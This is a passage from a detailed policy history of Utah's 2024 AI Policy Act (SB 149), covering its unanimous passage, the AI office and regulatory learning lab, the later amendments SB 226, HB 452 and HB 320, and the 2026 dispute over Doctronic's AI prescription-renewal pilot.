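SB 149 passed unanimously partly because Utah legislators vote against bills less often than an outsider might expect. The Senate committee recommended nine bills on the morning of 8 February, and only one, on the re-employment of retired public workers, drew a vote against. The cost-sharing bill that Chinn opposed passed 7-0-1, although six witnesses opposed it and only two supported it, not counting its presenters. SB 149's companion bills also passed both chambers without a vote against. Kwan's passed the Senate 27-0-2 and the House 70-0-5,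 according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 66 Criminal Offense Amendments* (2024). The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 148 Artificial Pornographic Images Amendments* (2024) gives the votes on Defay's as 70-0-5 in the House and 29-0-0 in the Senate. The unanimous vote on SB 149 is therefore weak evidence that legislators were enthusiastic about it.

At the launch of the AI office in July 2024, Moss said that people in other states often asked him how Utah had united industry and government behind a bill that both protected consumers and promoted innovation, TechBuzz News reported. He answered that Utah's legislators "actually like each other" and look for solutions together instead of trying to outdo the other party. He was celebrating his own law, but the voting figures are consistent with his explanation. However, friendliness among legislators would help every bill equally, so it does not explain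 why no witnesses opposed SB 149 when six opposed the cost-sharing bill.

Consultation might explain why the bill changed so little. Cullimore and Moss had spent months talking to companies and researchers, and anyone with a serious objection had time to raise it before the bill appeared. By comparison, a bill on licensing eyelash technicians that the committee took up the same morning was already on its second substitute, and the committee amended it again. But the broken reference in the privacy section suggests that Cullimore's bill also changed little partly because few people read it closely.

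The Department of Commerce's backing also helped. The department, which would enforce the rules and run the laboratory, presented the bill, and its account would pay for the office. This removed a common obstacle, an agency telling legislators that it cannot do what a bill asks.

The most convincing reason for the unanimous votes is that the bill required so little. Most businesses only had to answer honestly when a customer asked whether they were talking to AI, and the liability rule restated what many lawyers would have advised anyway. Brandon Reilly, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told IAPP that Utah's approach was simpler than the risk-based rules of other states because it mainly clarified that existing laws apply to generative AI. Colorado, by comparison, already let people opt out of profiling for automated decisions and required assessments of riskier activities. A sceptic might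 have disliked SB 149's new office and its power to relax rules, but both had a repeal date a year after they took effect. Licensed professionals had more to lose, but no professional association appears among the witnesses.

The bill could also appeal to legislators with different priorities, since it included disclosure rules for consumers and a laboratory for businesses. The Utah House of Representatives emphasized the business side in its *2024 Legislative Session Accomplishments* (2024), which lists SB 149 as having created "an innovative regulatory space for AI companies".

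### Enrolment and signature

The Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate both signed the bill on 28 February. The legislature's staff finished enrolling it on 8 March, and it reached Cox on 12 March. The Utah Governor's Office's *Bills* explains that a governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Cox signed SB 149 on 13 March, about a week before the date by which IAPP had expected it to become law. He signed SB 66 and HB 148 the same day, as well as HB 238, according to Utah PTA's *HB0238S01* (2024). The legislature's entry for the signing of SB 149 includes no statement from Cox. He explained his support in July, when the office opened, saying that the choice between regulating AI companies and letting them innovate was a false one.

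## Taking effect and being revised, May 2024 to 2026

All of SB 149 took effect on 1 May 2024. The Division of Consumer Protection already existed, so it could immediately enforce the disclosure duties and the ban on blaming the AI. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still needed a director, staff, rules for applicants and a first subject to study, and it had one year before its chapter expired.

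### The office opens

The office began work in May and opened to the public on 8 July, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*. Its director was Zach Boyd, the BYU professor who had spoken for the bill at the House hearing. The law left that appointment to Busse.

ElizaChat, whose co-founder Dave Barney had testified at both hearings, was the first company to apply for regulatory mitigation. TechBuzz News described it as a start-up from Lehi, south of Salt Lake City, with $1.5 million in seed investment. Barney said at the launch that, as a father, he did not want "some random AI" doing psychotherapy on his children, and that the more his company showed the state, the better its chance to shape policy.

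Two of the nine members of the public who had supported the bill were therefore among the first to work under it. This suggests that only a small group of people was involved with the bill, but it isn't evidence of anything improper. Both had backed the bill openly, and a new state office looking for an AI expert and a willing company would naturally start with people it had already met.

At the launch, Boyd described mitigation more broadly than the bill had. KSL NewsRadio reported him saying that a company might want to do something that "may be illegal because of laws that were written 50 years ago", and that the office could arrange a temporary trial and collect data for a permanent policy. The bill's list of relief mostly covered penalties, so Boyd's version relied on the list's final phrase, "other terms".

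### The first study becomes a law

The laboratory's first subject was generative AI in mental health care. Busse wanted to know which chatbot activities should need a licence and how to protect the intimate details people share with chatbots. The office surveyed licensed professionals, held a listening tour and reported to the Business and Labor Interim Committee that autumn. By then the office had approved its rules and signed an agreement with ElizaChat, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). The report says about 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, but it doesn't give the number of respondents or the question they were asked.

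The office proposed limits on selling client data and on advertising, guidelines for clinicians who use AI, and a safe harbour for developers. The safe harbour would protect developers from unlicensed-practice laws and some negligence claims if they followed clinical best practice, kept humans overseeing the product until it proved safe, and paid for an outside audit.

In March 2025 Cox signed HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots. It bans suppliers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, restricts advertising, and gives suppliers a defence if they document their safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum credits the office's consultations and the ElizaChat agreement with shaping the law.

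This is the best evidence that SB 149's design worked as its sponsors had promised, since a question the office studied led to a statute within a year. The trial probably contributed less than the consultations, because ElizaChat's agreement was less than eight months old when legislators passed HB 452, which left little time to learn from its users.

### Cullimore narrows his own rule

In February 2025 Cullimore told a Senate committee that his disclosure law was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for small businesses such as salons and barber shops, which don't handle sensitive information, The Salt Lake Tribune reported. His new bill, SB 226, repealed the consumer protection section of SB 149 and replaced it with a separate chapter. The differences below come from the Utah Legislature's enrolled text of SB 149 and its *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025).

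| | SB 149, from 1 May 2024 | SB 226, from 7 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Interacts with a person by text, audio or visual means | Is designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer |
| Ordinary businesses | Disclose if the person asks or prompts | Disclose if the person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" |
| Where that duty applies | Any activity under the laws the division enforces | Consumer transactions |
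| Regulated occupations | Disclose at the start whenever AI is part of the service | Disclose at the start only if the interaction is "high-risk" |
| Safe harbour | None | No enforcement if the AI discloses itself clearly at the outset and throughout |
| Fine | Up to $2,500 per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation |

An interaction is high-risk if it collects sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or if it gives personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. The division can add other uses by rule.

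Cullimore's complaint makes sense only for the duty on regulated occupations. An ordinary shop already had to disclose its use of AI only when asked, but barbers and cosmetologists need a state licence, so SB 149 put them under the same rule as psychologists. SB 226 described sensitive interactions directly instead of relying on the licence alone, though somewhat imprecisely. It doesn't define "financial data", so a licensed barber whose booking assistant takes card numbers might still have to disclose that the assistant is AI.

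The Tribune and StateScoop made the change look larger than it was by leaving out the condition "if asked". The Tribune wrote that the 2024 law required any business the division regulates to disclose its AI, and StateScoop described the duty in much the same way. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* distinguished between the two duties.

Some descriptions of the new law are also too broad. The enacted duty to disclose AI use upfront falls only on individuals in regulated occupations. A budgeting app with no licensed professional involved only has to answer honestly when asked whether it is AI. But when Cullimore said that in high-risk cases "the consumer should know upfront", the Standard-Examiner took this to cover any chatbot that offers financial, legal or medical advice. The text of the safe harbour requires disclosure both at the start and throughout,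 but the Future of Privacy Forum says it applies to disclosure at the start "or" throughout.

SB 226 was stricter in one respect, because it made any breach of the new chapter also a breach of the Consumer Sales Practices Act, so that act's remedies apply too.

The new definition of generative AI now also applies to the ban on blaming the AI, which Cullimore may not have intended. In the example from his 2024 slides, a consultancy's software produced an advertisement with a celebrity's likeness. Software of that kind isn't designed to simulate conversation with a consumer, so the ban may no longer cover this example. The consultancy would probably still be liable under ordinary law.

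The criminal section has a similar problem. SB 149 defined generative AI there by reference to the consumer protection section, and SB 226 repealed that section without updating the reference.

The Standard-Examiner reported that SB 226 passed both chambers unanimously. AGORA's *Utah SB 226 (Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments 2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the bill's enactment to 27 March.

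### The repeal date and the chapter number

The enrolled SB 149 placed the AI office in chapter 70 of the commerce title, but it is now in chapter 72. The number changed between March and June 2024. Later bills cite the original 2024 law as the source of the chapter 72 sections and cite no renumbering act, so the legislature's staff probably assigned the new number when they added the law to the code.

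That left the repeal clause referring to the wrong chapter. In a special session in June 2024, the Utah Legislature passed *Sunset and Repeal Date Code Corrections* (2024), a long clean-up bill sponsored by Moss. It changed "Chapter 70, Artificial Intelligence Act" to "Chapter 72, Artificial Intelligence Policy Act" and left the repeal date at 1 May 2025.

Two bills then extended it. SB 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), only moved the date to 1 July 2027. LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0226 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that SB 226 had contained the same extension since at least 14 February, when Cullimore proposed its second substitute. He introduced SB 332 ten days later, most likely so that the office would survive if a dispute over disclosure defeated SB 226.

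Ordinary bills from the 2025 session took effect on 7 May, six days after the chapter was due to lapse. Both bills therefore let the extension start on the governor's signature if two-thirds of each chamber approved. Gluck (2025) records in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* that Cox signed both in late March. Because the vote for SB 226 was unanimous, the extension almost certainly took effect about five weeks before the deadline. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) confirms the new repeal date.

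### The prescription pilot and the 2026 rewrite

The National Law Review reported that by January 2026 the office had signed mitigation agreements with three companies: ElizaChat, Doctronic and Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions. The fiscal analysts' 2024 fee estimate implied about 16 laboratory participants a year, although participants don't have to seek mitigation.

Doctronic's 12-month agreement was the boldest. Its software renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, and Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, calls the programme the first in the country to authorise autonomous AI renewals. It covers 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, but agreeing with a doctor's plan is not quite the same as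 noticing when a patient should stop taking a drug.

Doctronic needed permission to do something that normally requires a licence, so a smaller fine would have been little use to it. SB 149 allowed for such permission only indirectly, through "other terms" and a passing reference to rules that an agreement might waive.

The Utah Legislature made the power explicit in 2026 with HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*, which redefines a mitigation agreement as one that lets a participant use AI "despite a law or rule" that might hinder that use. It took effect on 6 May, about four months after the state announced the Doctronic agreement. Representative Paul Cutler sponsored the bill, and Cullimore carried it in the Senate. The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker gives the votes as 69-0-6 in the House and 28-0-1 in the Senate. One member of the House committee voted against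 it, whereas nobody had voted against SB 149.

The bill, now Chapter 127 of the 2026 laws, made several other changes:

- The office must regularly audit how participants use their AI, and every agreement must set out reporting requirements and any disclosures to consumers.
- A company can ask for a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing law applies to its product.
- Courts, public schools and universities, and local governments can be parties to agreements.
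- The office can extend an agreement twice instead of once, for a total of three years.
- Limits on the number of users and on location became optional.
- The laboratory's aim changed from encouraging "development" of AI to encouraging "responsible deployment".

HB 320 also repealed the section that made participants keep records and immediately report any harm to consumers. The Utah Office of AI Policy can still require both, and its *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for quarterly data from companies, along with a public report. But such duties now depend on the office's rules and contracts, and a future director could relax them without asking legislators.

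The rewrite also fixed a wrong section number, as the 2024 committee amendment had. The code's definition of the office had come to cite section 13-74-201, which was in the wrong chapter, and SB 226 had repeated the error.

As of December 2026, the office, the laboratory and the agreements depend on the amended chapter 72, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which expires on 1 July 2027 unless legislators extend it again. The 2027 session is their last regular chance to do so. The disclosure rules are now in chapter 77, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and have no repeal date. Chapter 72 still does not say what happens to agreements that outlast it. This gap dates from 2024 and has grown, since Doctronic's agreement could run until January 2029 with two extensions.

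### Praise and criticism

Early assessments were mostly friendly. Nick Hafen, who teaches legal technology at BYU's law school, told TechBuzz News (2024) that SB 149 prevented major harm to consumers while leaving companies room to experiment, but he doubted anyone could write a bill on generative AI "without potential problems". The same article mentions in a parenthesis that the Department of Commerce "crafted" SB 149, which is another hint about who wrote the bill, though the interview was about something else.

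ALEC based its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act on SB 149 and promoted the model bill to other states for 2025. It liked that SB 149 eased regulatory burdens and put responsibility on those who use AI rather than on the developers of general-purpose models. ALEC campaigns for lighter regulation, so its approval is stronger evidence of the bill's politics than of how well it protects people.

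There is little published criticism of SB 149 itself. IAPP observed in 2024 that it "does little to regulate the technology itself", though more as a description than a complaint. Serious opposition came only in 2026 and targeted how the office had used its power to relax rules. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern. They wanted the pilot stopped, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a prescription renewal meets the standard of care.

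The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), refusing to suspend the pilot. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, that licensed physicians oversaw the current phase, and that the software was "operating safely at the standard of care". The evidence was still thin, as the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed two monthly reports from the company after about three months of operation.

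In May the consumer group Public Citizen also wrote to the office. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that a renewal often takes individual judgement, for instance about new side effects or overdue laboratory tests, and that pilots like this could make AI medicine seem normal before there is independent evidence for it.

The board's complaint stems from the 2024 drafting of SB 149, which gave licensing boards no vote on mitigation agreements. The Division of Professional Licensing could therefore approve the pilot without the consent of the board that advises on medical licences.

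Cullimore had defended the light approach long before this dispute. At a forum the week after Cox signed the bill, he said government always reacts to the private sector on technology and "that's actually a good thing", according to KSL's *State leaders don't want to get 'behind the ball' on artificial intelligence*. He admitted that the state had reacted too late on privacy and social media, and said the laboratory would let companies and government "link arms" to assess risks early. That is a reasonable case for supervised trials, but it leaves open the board's question about who should supervise them.
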